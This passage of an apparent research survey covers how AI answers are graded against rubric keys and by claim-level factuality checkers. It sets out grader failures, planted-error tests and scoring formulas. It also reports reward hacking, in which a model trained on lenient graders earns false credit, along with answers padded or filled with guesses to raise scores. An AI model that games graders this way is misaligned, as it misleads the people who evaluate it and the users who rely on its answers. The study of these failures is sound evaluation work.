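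Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria that the physicians and their drafting model had adapted. Regrading alone changed 7.3%, so the adaptation probably caused more than half of the changes. The models' average score rose by only 0.027, and their rankings before and after the adaptation were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817.

Removing suspect exam keys and splitting bundled criteria also left rankings mostly unchanged. A faulty key may therefore be good enough to show which of two clearly different models is better. It is much less trustworthy for deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use, or for identifying what is wrong with a particular answer.

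### When the grader disagrees with the key

A model grader may not follow the key when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by deliberately giving graders wrong references.

One experiment used four sets of short factual questions and replaced each reference answer with another of the same type. In a question about a goalkeeper, for example, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, replaces Gianluigi Buffon. Each question had one sentence-length answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Thirteen models then judged both answers against each reference. "Accuracy" here means following the supplied reference even when it is false, so with John as the reference, the grader should accept "John" and reject "Buffon".

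The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. A random replacement comes from another question in the set, while a plausible one is a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. One of the two answers the grader judges matches the replacement and so changes with it, which is why accuracy with the original reference also differs between the two tests.

| Grader | Original → random replacement | Original → plausible replacement |
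|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A grader that rejected every answer would score 50%, close to GPT-4o's result with random replacements. Wrong rejections seem to be the main problem, since accuracy fell most when the answer matched the false reference and the grader should have accepted it.

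The graders could follow the instructions. When Lee and colleagues used a grader's own mistaken belief as the replacement, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although the same prompt helped with plausible replacements. The questions were short and some of the replacements were absurd, so the effect may be larger or smaller for detailed key points about a long answer.

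A grader that follows the key as closely as GPT-5 does will repeat nearly every error in it. One that sometimes departs from the key, like GPT-4o, may accept some correct answers that the key contradicts, but it is then grading from memory, and readers of the score can't tell which verdicts came from the key.

Graders' resistance to wrong references is also a poor way to catch outdated keys. On questions about fast-changing facts, graders lost little accuracy when the reference was wrong, which means they mostly accepted it. They resisted more on stable facts, where keys are less likely to be outdated.

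A practical compromise is to have the grader follow the key but record any disagreement separately. A person can then check the disputed point against a source and, if the key is wrong, correct it for every answer at once.

A grader can follow a key only if it lists the facts to check. One HealthBench criterion requires that an answer contain no factually incorrect information but doesn't list the facts, so a grader without documents has to rely on memory. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 verdicts on this kind of criterion, each with labels from two clinicians and GPT-4.1. The clinicians disagreed on about 25% of them, and all three labels matched on 66.2%. Even if all the matching labels are right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, because agreement doesn't show which labels are right in the remaining cases.

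### Tying each key point to a source

The best repair is to record what each key point rests on, so that anyone can check it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Attach a supporting passage to each key point, and note the document's title, date and version.
2. Check that the passage supports the key point and applies to the question. A guideline for adults may say exactly what the key says and still be wrong for a child.
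3. Rewrite points that the passage supports only in part, and drop those that no passage supports.
4. Give the key a date and version number. When a source changes, recheck the points that depend on it and regrade the affected answers.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a Chinese medical test with 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that states a medical claim links to a passage in a specific version of a document. An AI system searched about 40,000 vetted documents and labeled each criterion as verified, short of evidence or unsuited to the case. Physicians then reviewed its findings, and the test includes only criteria that they could trace to a passage. The links should let users find every criterion affected by a revised guideline, but Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested this across successive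 versions.

The process can be almost fully automatic. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with an American guideline on lung cancer, followed its citations three levels deep, and froze the resulting collection of papers. An AI agent wrote the key points from these documents and recorded its sources. Patient cases without adequate evidence were left out, and the published sample has 92 questions with 1,691 key points. Freezing the documents makes the key reproducible, but the key will go out of date.

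The screenplay can serve as the source for questions about a film's plot. In *LF-VIDEOQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) had a model draft key points about what the characters in 94 films believe, then check each point against the screenplay. The model removed unsupported points and rewrote partly supported ones. If the remaining points no longer answered the question, it rewrote the question, as it did for about one in ten of the questions released. Two people later reviewed 494 of the surviving points. Both judged 80.4% to be supported, so at least one reviewer had doubts about nearly a fifth of the points that had passed the automatic check. Some of these doubts may be differences of opinion, since the reviewers' agreement beyond chance was limited, but it is still worth having people check a sample.

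Sources don't fix every fault in a key. Dropping every unsupported point could make the key less complete, because some expert knowledge isn't in any guideline. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, most of the sources are Chinese, so answers based on equivalent international guidance may lose credit. Some criteria also require an answer to name its source, although the prompt asks only for an interpretation of the case, so a correct conclusion could still score badly. The models earned an average of 16.5% of the points in that category.

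The source also has to be the right kind of document. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with a published case of a woman whose recurrent pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They wrote a multiple-choice question about her case, gave Gemini the drug's official US label, and used checking prompts from an existing medical test. Gemini confirmed the wrong answer, that the drug would be ineffective. When they added the case report, it chose the right one: effective, with low certainty. A drug label covers approved uses, so the omission of another use is not evidence that the drug doesn't work for it.

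## How an answer can match the key and still make unsupported claims

A key can be correct, up to date and fully sourced, and an answer that scores well on it can still contain many claims that no document supports. An invented example shows how this happens. Someone asks how to contest a parking fine in the fictional town of Norbridge, and the key has five points:

1. Drivers have 28 days to appeal.
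2. They have to appeal in writing.
3. They should attach evidence, such as photographs.
4. An appeal filed within 14 days puts the fine on hold.
5. A driver who loses can go to an independent tribunal.

Answer A makes 12 claims. Three of them correctly state points 1, 2 and 5. A fourth, that an appeal puts the fine on hold, is wrong because it leaves out the 14-day limit. A driver who appeals on day 20 and waits for the result will owe a surcharge, but the grader still credits point 4. The key doesn't cover the other eight claims. The town's documents support four of them, such as the opening hours of the parking office, but not the other four, such as a claim that the council accepts most first appeals.

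Answer B makes six claims, all supported. Three of them state points 1, 2 and 3.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the key | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall, counting only points correctly stated | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Precision | 7/12 = 0.58 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

Someone who sees only the scores on the key will choose answer A. A scores higher only because the grader gave it a false credit on point 4, marking the point as met although the answer doesn't properly state it. Without this mistake, the answers would tie at 0.60, but A would still contain five unsupported claims.

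Four of those five are outside the key, so deleting them would raise A's precision to 7/8 without changing its score on the key. False credits and claims outside the key therefore need different remedies, and a grader who never gives a false credit can still miss most of what is wrong with an answer.

### Claims outside the key cost nothing

Some evaluators acknowledge that they ignore extra claims. In their test on film plots, Shaar and colleagues have the judge label each point in the key as asserted, contradicted or omitted, and they don't grade anything else in the answer. A model could invent a subplot without lowering its score, as long as the subplot contradicts nothing in the key.

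In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often real medical rubrics miss an error. The model o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. A second model then inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a made-up study, and left the rest unchanged. A judge scored both versions against each test's own criteria.

The most common result on all three tests was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original answer won 59.9% of the comparisons on HealthBench, where chance would give 50%. The result was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench. In some pairs, the version with the planted error scored higher.

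Twelve clinical reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could do so, yet the rubrics were especially bad at detecting these errors. A physician who writes a criterion about recommending the right drug can't list every wrong dose a model might give.

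Incomplete coverage explains these ties better than careless grading does. In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the pairs whose errors were hardest to detect, the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. The main test is limited because nobody had verified o3's original answers, some of which may already have contained errors.

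Giving the judge a reference does not solve the problem if the reference doesn't cover the claim being checked. *JuryProbe* (2026) reports a control experiment in which a panel of model judges with reference texts accepted 42 of 300 statements to which the experimenters had added a contradiction. The references did not contain the added material, so nothing in them conflicted with it. A panel without the references rejected many of the same statements.

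### A planted-error test with two kinds of rubric

How a rubric is built affects how many errors it catches. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for research reports. In the ordinary method, a model receives a question, searches for relevant passages and writes criteria from what it finds. The paper's own method starts from the evidence instead. A model breaks a broad topic into ever narrower subquestions, retrieves documents for each one, and then uses the narrowest subquestions to write both the criteria and the question the report has to answer.

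For the test, a model they had trained wrote reports on 750 questions. They made a corrupted copy of each report by changing three to five facts, such as names, dates and years, or by reversing a negation ("was not replicated" became "was replicated"). The same judge scored both versions with each rubric, and a rubric succeeded if the original report scored higher. The ordinary rubrics failed in 99 of the 750 cases (13.2%), and the evidence-based ones failed in 46 (6.1%).

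These counts understate the problem, because a tie counts as only half a miss. If every miss was a tie, the corruption made no difference to the score in 198 cases with the ordinary rubrics and in 92 with the evidence-based ones. The test was also easy, because a rubric had to catch only one of several errors in a report. If it had a 40% chance of catching each error independently, it would catch at least one of four about 87% of the time. This helps explain why the rubrics did so much better here than in the medical tests, where each answer contained one planted error.

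The comparison is also biased toward the evidence-based rubrics, because the questions came from the same evidence and the model that wrote the reports had trained on rubrics of this kind. Its reports therefore probably contained more of the facts that the criteria required. Still, the result fits the medical findings. Criteria tied to specific facts detect changes to those facts. A rubric in this collection had only about seven criteria, roughly four of them factual, so much of a long report goes unchecked.

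### Credit for points the answer does not make

The most detailed evidence on false credits comes from a training experiment. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader gives credit too easily, the model learns to exploit this, which researchers call reward hacking. The score then rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure.

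In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

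At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were false, weighted by criterion.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

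On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credits.

These percentages are much higher than an ordinary evaluation would produce, because they cover only newly earned credits and because training rewards answers that the grader wrongly credits. On answers from the untrained model, the panel's majority judged 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in medicine and 19.8% in science to be false credits. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

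Mahmoud and colleagues used other models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. The examples in this table are invented and refer to the parking question.

| What the grader accepted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound point | 36.0% | The point requires a written appeal with evidence, and the answer mentions only the writing |
| Something implied or incompletely stated | 34.6% | The answer says that an appeal puts the fine on hold, without the 14-day limit |
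| A related idea on the same topic | 29.4% | The point requires the independent tribunal, and the answer suggests complaining to the mayor |

Claims with a missing qualifier, contrast or reason, like the one in answer A, account for 16.6% of false credits. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training.

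A judge can also give credit without paying much attention to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote HealthBench criteria to ask for the opposite, while the answers stayed the same. The judge should have reversed its verdicts, but did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by one model and 32.2% for those written by another. Such a judge seems to grade its general impression of the answer. This can't be true of all judges, because the best ones marked single criteria accurately in the tests by Peng and colleagues. Checking a particular judge by reversing a few criteria takes little effort.

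### A better rubric score and a worse answer

The strong grader gave far fewer false credits, so the model it trained should have improved. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models judged each pair both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

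The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves caused this. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% depends on the absence of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model could earn points by adding relevant-looking material, and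 it lost few for the errors that came with it.

This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with different weights to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each training configuration only once.

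Much of the fall in factual correctness could come from longer answers with a similar error rate. Judges were instructed to count false claims, and the rating scale depended on the number of errors, not their share of all claims. Meeting more presence criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The fall therefore doesn't show that the trained model was wrong more often per claim, though more false claims are still bad for a reader who may act on any of them.

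The panel's members are models, which may share blind spots with each other and with the training graders. When marking a separate set of answers with a rubric, each member agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This check did not cover the comparisons made without a rubric.

The same comparison on HealthBench, whose human-written criteria put 22.5% of their weight on what an answer should not contain, gave a milder result. Completeness rose by 0.84 and factual correctness fell by 0.42. Among the 718 prompts where the judges reached a clear majority both with and without the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 68% with it and the original model on 57% without it. The smaller gap is consistent with penalties helping, although the two sets of rubrics also differ in other ways.

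### When the evidence does not settle the question

Some questions have no known answer. Under a key that lists facts to mention, a response that says so can score low while a confident guess scores well. In that case the key contains the unsupported claim, so even a grader who applies the key perfectly will reward that claim.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, wrote 169 tasks to test for this. Each one has a small packet of documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion the documents can't support. A separate certificate lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The procedure has four steps:

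1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring attempt against the certificate.

The rubric fails if the attempt violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

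One question required a single probability, to one decimal place, that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contained no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. In its rubric, Claude Sonnet treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero and assigned full marks on one criterion to "0.0%". The answer that gave this number scored 100 out of 100, while the answer that correctly explained that the documents provide no such probability scored 36.

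Across the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric-writing models attempted, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most robust rubrics and GPT-5.4-mini the least robust. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics written directly from the certificates failed on none. The test design partly explains that zero, since the same certificate supplied both the rubric and the final check. Still, the result shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these questions if its writer knows what the evidence does not settle.

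The failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked the certificates, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Qin and colleagues could not establish which model was most accurate.

How often rubrics fail also depends on the type of question. Rubrics from three Claude models failed 52% to 60% of the time when the evidence was insufficient, but never when the question rested on a false premise that the documents contradicted.

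The problem was less severe when no model was trying to beat the rubric. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric. For 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the highest-scoring answer was always honest. The other five tasks had no honest answers for any rubric to pick. A weak key is therefore most dangerous when a model trains on it or can read it.

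### Short answers leave less room for error

Even so, a match with a reference is usually some evidence that an answer is correct. For short factual answers, graders more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that, in a sample of 624 answers, a judge with reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. In a later sample, about 4% of the answers that had counted as correct were wrong.

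If a question asks for the year of a treaty, the year is usually the only claim that matters, and the key covers it. The answer has little room for extra claims, and the key has no multi-part point that the grader might check only in part. A page-long answer may match five key points and make fifty other claims. A grader's reliability on short answers is weak evidence that it can judge those fifty.

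### What the remedies leave uncaught

Negative points are the most direct way to penalize errors, but the deductions are often small. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) give 5 points for an essential fact and deduct only 1 or 2 for a common mistake. An answer with one essential fact and two of the listed mistakes still nets at least 1 point.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives its judge stricter rules. The judge can give a criterion at most 40 out of 100 if a core factual claim turns out to be false, and it can't count unsupported items added to a list as better coverage. But the judge is allowed to apply only the criteria it receives, so an error unrelated to those criteria doesn't lower the score.

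Negative points catch only errors that someone foresaw, and they miss some of those. Farrow and colleagues added criteria for the types of error they had planted. The judge then caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but the criteria had specified what kinds of error to look for. The judge also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

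Splitting compound criteria into single facts addresses only the false credits for partly met points, which made up 36.0% of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. It can also give credit for a false claim when one part is a condition for the other, so a condition has to stay in the same criterion as the claim it limits. Suppose the Norbridge key listed the 14-day limit as a separate sixth point. Answer A would lose that point but would now fully earn the one for saying that an appeal puts the fine on hold, which is false without the limit. It would score 4/6, still ahead of answer B with 3/6.

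Requiring a quotation makes it harder for a grader to credit something that isn't in the answer. In Nagl's proposed procedure for grading legal answers, the judge must quote the passage that earns each credit, and a program checks that the passage appears in the answer. If it doesn't, the procedure records a system error and the student loses no points. The check catches invented quotations but not inadequate ones. For example, "An appeal puts the fine on hold" would pass because it appears in answer A, even though it omits the time limit. A person reviewing the grades would at least notice the omission quickly.

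A similar requirement had a modest effect on judges that look for errors using a source document. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), making a judge cite a numbered sentence from the source for each error reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before. The share of errors found rose by about 32 percentage points, entirely because the judge had access to the source. More precise instructions about what counts as an error reduced false alarms but didn't help the judge find more errors.

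Better instructions for the model that writes the rubric help somewhat. When Qin and colleagues told three models to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming, the failure rates on the 45 hard tasks fell from 36–67% to 22–49%. Only one of the three improvements was clearly larger than chance would explain, and even that result is weak after allowing for three comparisons.

Stronger graders give fewer false credits, but even the best give some. In one of the errors that Peng and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrongly marked a report as meeting the criterion that all its information fall within 2019 to 2023. Using a stronger grader also doesn't help with claims that the key doesn't cover. When Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result.

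Without a key, even a strong judge asked for an overall verdict may not know enough to assess the answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested 19 models as judges of research reports and found that gaps in knowledge limited how well they judged, particularly when a report required recent information.

A source check can find errors that no criterion mentions. Farrow and colleagues used a model with a search tool to check 380 pairs of answers that had received equal scores under the HealthBench rubrics. The model picked out the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have marked real mistakes by o3 and others may have been false alarms,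 but only a further check could show how many of each there were.

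## Checking an answer claim by claim

A source check usually has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself.
3. Set aside anything that nobody could check, such as opinions.
4. Look for evidence about each remaining claim.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
6. Compute a score from the verdicts.

Language models now do most of this work, usually with a search engine. Suppose that another answer about parking fines in fictional Norbridge contains this passage:

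> Norbridge has its own parking appeals office. It moved to Mill Street in 2019. If you appeal within 14 days, the fine goes on hold. Appealing is well worth the effort, and the council accepts most first appeals.

The table follows the passage through the first five steps.

| First split | Claim that stands alone | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbridge has its own parking appeals office | Unchanged | The council's website lists the office | Supported |
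| It moved to Mill Street in 2019 | The Norbridge parking appeals office moved to Mill Street in 2019 | A council notice dates the move to 2021 | Contradicted |
| The fine goes on hold | If a driver appeals a Norbridge parking fine within 14 days, the fine goes on hold | The town's parking rules contain this provision | Supported |
| Appealing is well worth the effort | Set aside as an opinion | | |
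| The council accepts most first appeals | The Norbridge council accepts most first appeals against parking fines | No document gives a success rate | Not settled |

Two of the four checkable claims have support, so the passage's precision is 2/4, or 0.50. A different system could score the same text differently, because each step involves choices.

### Splitting the text

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into the smallest units, short statements that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 of these on average. VeriScore, from 2024, keeps an event or state together with its details. It would treat the office's move to Mill Street in 2019 as one claim, whereas FActScore would tend to separate the street from the year.

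The number of claims checked in a long answer varies widely between systems. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several systems on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE, a 2024 system that extended FActScore's method beyond biographies, checked 94 claims per answer, and VeriScore checked 34. ElementCheck, which judges whole sentences where it can, checked 18.

Even a single system doesn't always split a text into the same claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore come from the splitting alone.

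### Making each claim stand alone

A search for "It moved to Mill Street in 2019" is useless unless "it" is replaced with the name of the office. FActScore's splitter leaves such pronouns in place. Song and colleagues found the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" in its output. Unresolved pronouns matter less in a biography, where most claims are about the same person. SAFE added a step in which a model replaces vague references with names. VeriScore does this while splitting, because the model is given up to three sentences before the one being split and one sentence after it.

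A missing condition is harder to notice than a pronoun, because the claim still looks complete. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer stating that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted only the claim that the price could drop by that much. An analysis of jewelry demand might support the original sentence but not the forecast without its condition. The verdict would then change from supported to unsupported, although the answer contained no mistake.

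The Norbridge passage has the same problem. A grader who sees only "The fine goes on hold", without the 14-day limit, may reject a correct sentence.

Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user prompts, and judged 12.68% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, about half lacked a condition (roughly one in 15 of all claims), 38% contained an ambiguous name or term, and 6% made a comparison without stating what the comparison was with. The splitter also omitted an average of 1.24 claims per answer, mostly links between statements, such as one event causing another.

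VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE's procedure. Three models check for incomplete claims and lost links. If any of them reports a problem, a model restores the missing context or writes an additional claim for the lost link. Together, the three models found 89% of the incomplete claims that the annotators had identified. They also raise false alarms, but Liu and colleagues consider these mostly harmless because a complete claim should stay correct after rewriting. Compared with the best competing method, the repairs reduced incomplete claims by 19.2% and missing claims by 37%, so many of both remain.

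Models make fewer errors when extracting claims from simpler texts. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers, some of them biographies. They found that 13 claims (3.2%) needed more context and one misrepresented the answer. A low error rate on biographies is therefore weak evidence that extraction will work as well on explanations full of conditions and causes.

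A splitter can also hide an error by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of an answer with a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter replaces that statement with his correct date of birth, the checker finds support and the score rises. The same would happen in the Norbridge passage if the splitter changed 2019 to 2021. The simplest protection is to keep the original sentence next to each claim and compare the two.

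### Setting aside what nobody can check

FActScore treats everything in a text as checkable, and nearly everything in a biography is. SAFE does the same but adds a test of whether each claim is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues found that SAFE still extracted statements such as "I am 1000% better", while its relevance test removed some checkable claims. VeriScore is designed to extract only checkable claims from the start. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

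The filter lets some non-claims through. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators examine 300 claims from VeriScore, and both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. Each of these would count for or against the answer, depending on what the search happened to find.

A grader has to split the last sentence of the Norbridge passage before filtering it. Discarding the whole sentence as opinion would also discard its claim about first appeals, the claim a hopeful driver is most likely to rely on.

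### Finding evidence and giving a verdict

FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia. The later systems search the web, and the choice of documents can change the verdict. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

A claim often has several parts, so the grader needs a rule for judging the whole claim. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part, and as contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part. Other claims are inconclusive, because the evidence leaves part of the claim open or the results conflict. Under this rule, the claim about Mill Street is contradicted because the year is wrong, even though the office did move there.

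This table summarizes the main systems.

| System | What it checks | How it keeps the context | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Single pieces of information | It doesn't resolve pronouns | Wikipedia |
| SAFE (2024) | Single pieces of information | A second step replaces vague references | A web search for each claim |
| VeriScore (2024) | Checkable events and states with their details | The splitter reads neighboring sentences | A web search for each claim |
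| VeriFact (2025) | SAFE's claims after repair | Models restore conditions and links | Several web searches for each claim |
| ElementCheck (2026) | Sentences, and smaller parts of complex ones | The judge always sees the full sentence | A web search for each sentence, and another for unsettled parts |

FActScore's 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. InstructGPT had a precision of 42.5%, and ChatGPT's ranged from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Precision was also lower later in a biography, which is still a good reason to check more than the opening of a long answer.

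Web-based systems have since replaced FActScore for most subjects other than biographies. VeriScore is still widely used. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used it as their main measure in *Only Say What You Know*, where they trained models to leave out claims the models were unsure of.

### Computing the score

Let S be the number of supported claims, T the number of claims checked, and K the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. The standard formulas are:

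- **Precision**: P = S/T
- **Recall at K**: R = min(S/K, 1)
- **F1 at K**: F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

A model's overall score is the average over its answers. The Norbridge passage has S = 2 and T = 4. With K = 5, its precision is 0.50, its recall at K is 0.40, and its F1@K is 0.44.

When S is no larger than K, the last formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), here 4/9. Adding one more claim raises the denominator by 1 and, if the claim is supported, the numerator by 2. On average, the score rises whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the Norbridge answer, that threshold is only 22%. To maximize F1@K, a model should therefore add a guess that has a 25% chance of being supported, although the guess would probably lower its precision.

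Evaluators also have to decide what to do with answers that contain no checkable claims. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. One of their models had learned to reply with a word or two and scored 0.101 on a set of general questions. Leaving out the answers without claims would have raised its score to 0.781.

### Why K stands in for recall

Grading on precision alone rewards short answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to maximize precision, and its answers became shorter and less detailed.

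Measuring recall directly would require a list of the facts an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such a list infeasible to define for open-ended questions. SAFE instead uses a target number of facts, K, and VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers.

This makes the score depend on which models are in the test, so scores with different values of K are not comparable. If models that gave longer answers raised K from 5 to 10, the F1@K of the Norbridge passage would fall from 0.44 to 0.29 with no change in the text. Amatya and colleagues saw the scores of identical answers shift by more than 0.1, which was larger than the differences between most of the models they were comparing.

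A fixed K also does not account for differences between questions of the same type. Liu and colleagues note that it can overestimate how well an answer covers a simple question and underestimate how well it covers a complex one.

The more basic problem is that K can't show whether an answer states the important facts. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, so it would score well on F1@K, but it told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

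Such padding is common in ordinary answers too. Amatya and colleagues used a model to filter out claims that were supported but irrelevant to the question. The filter found such claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for each model that wrote at length. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. The true drop may be smaller, because human reviewers judged only 55% of the removals correct.

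Luo and colleagues report recall at K under the name "helpfulness". It would be safer to call it the amount of supported detail.

### How splitting can raise the score

The sentence about the office's move is wrong, and as a single claim it earns nothing. Suppose that an overeager splitter turns it into four claims:

- Mill Street is a street.
- 2019 is a year.
- The parking appeals office is an office.
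- The parking appeals office moved to Mill Street in 2019.

The first three are trivially true. The table shows the effect on the scores, again with K set at 5.

| | Supported claims | Precision | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 | |
| The wrong sentence as four claims | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | |
| The whole passage, sentence kept as one claim | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
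| The whole passage, sentence split into four | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The passage still contains the same error, but its F1@K has nearly doubled. Real splitters do produce claims like this. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number". It also split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being "Longwood House is a place" and the last that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If only the last claim were wrong, the description would score 75%.

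Splitting too little is also a problem, because one wrong detail then cancels everything correct in the claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year would reduce its value to zero. A system that splits it completely would check "France has a population of 64.5 million" without the exclusion, and might reject it because a document includes the overseas departments in its count.

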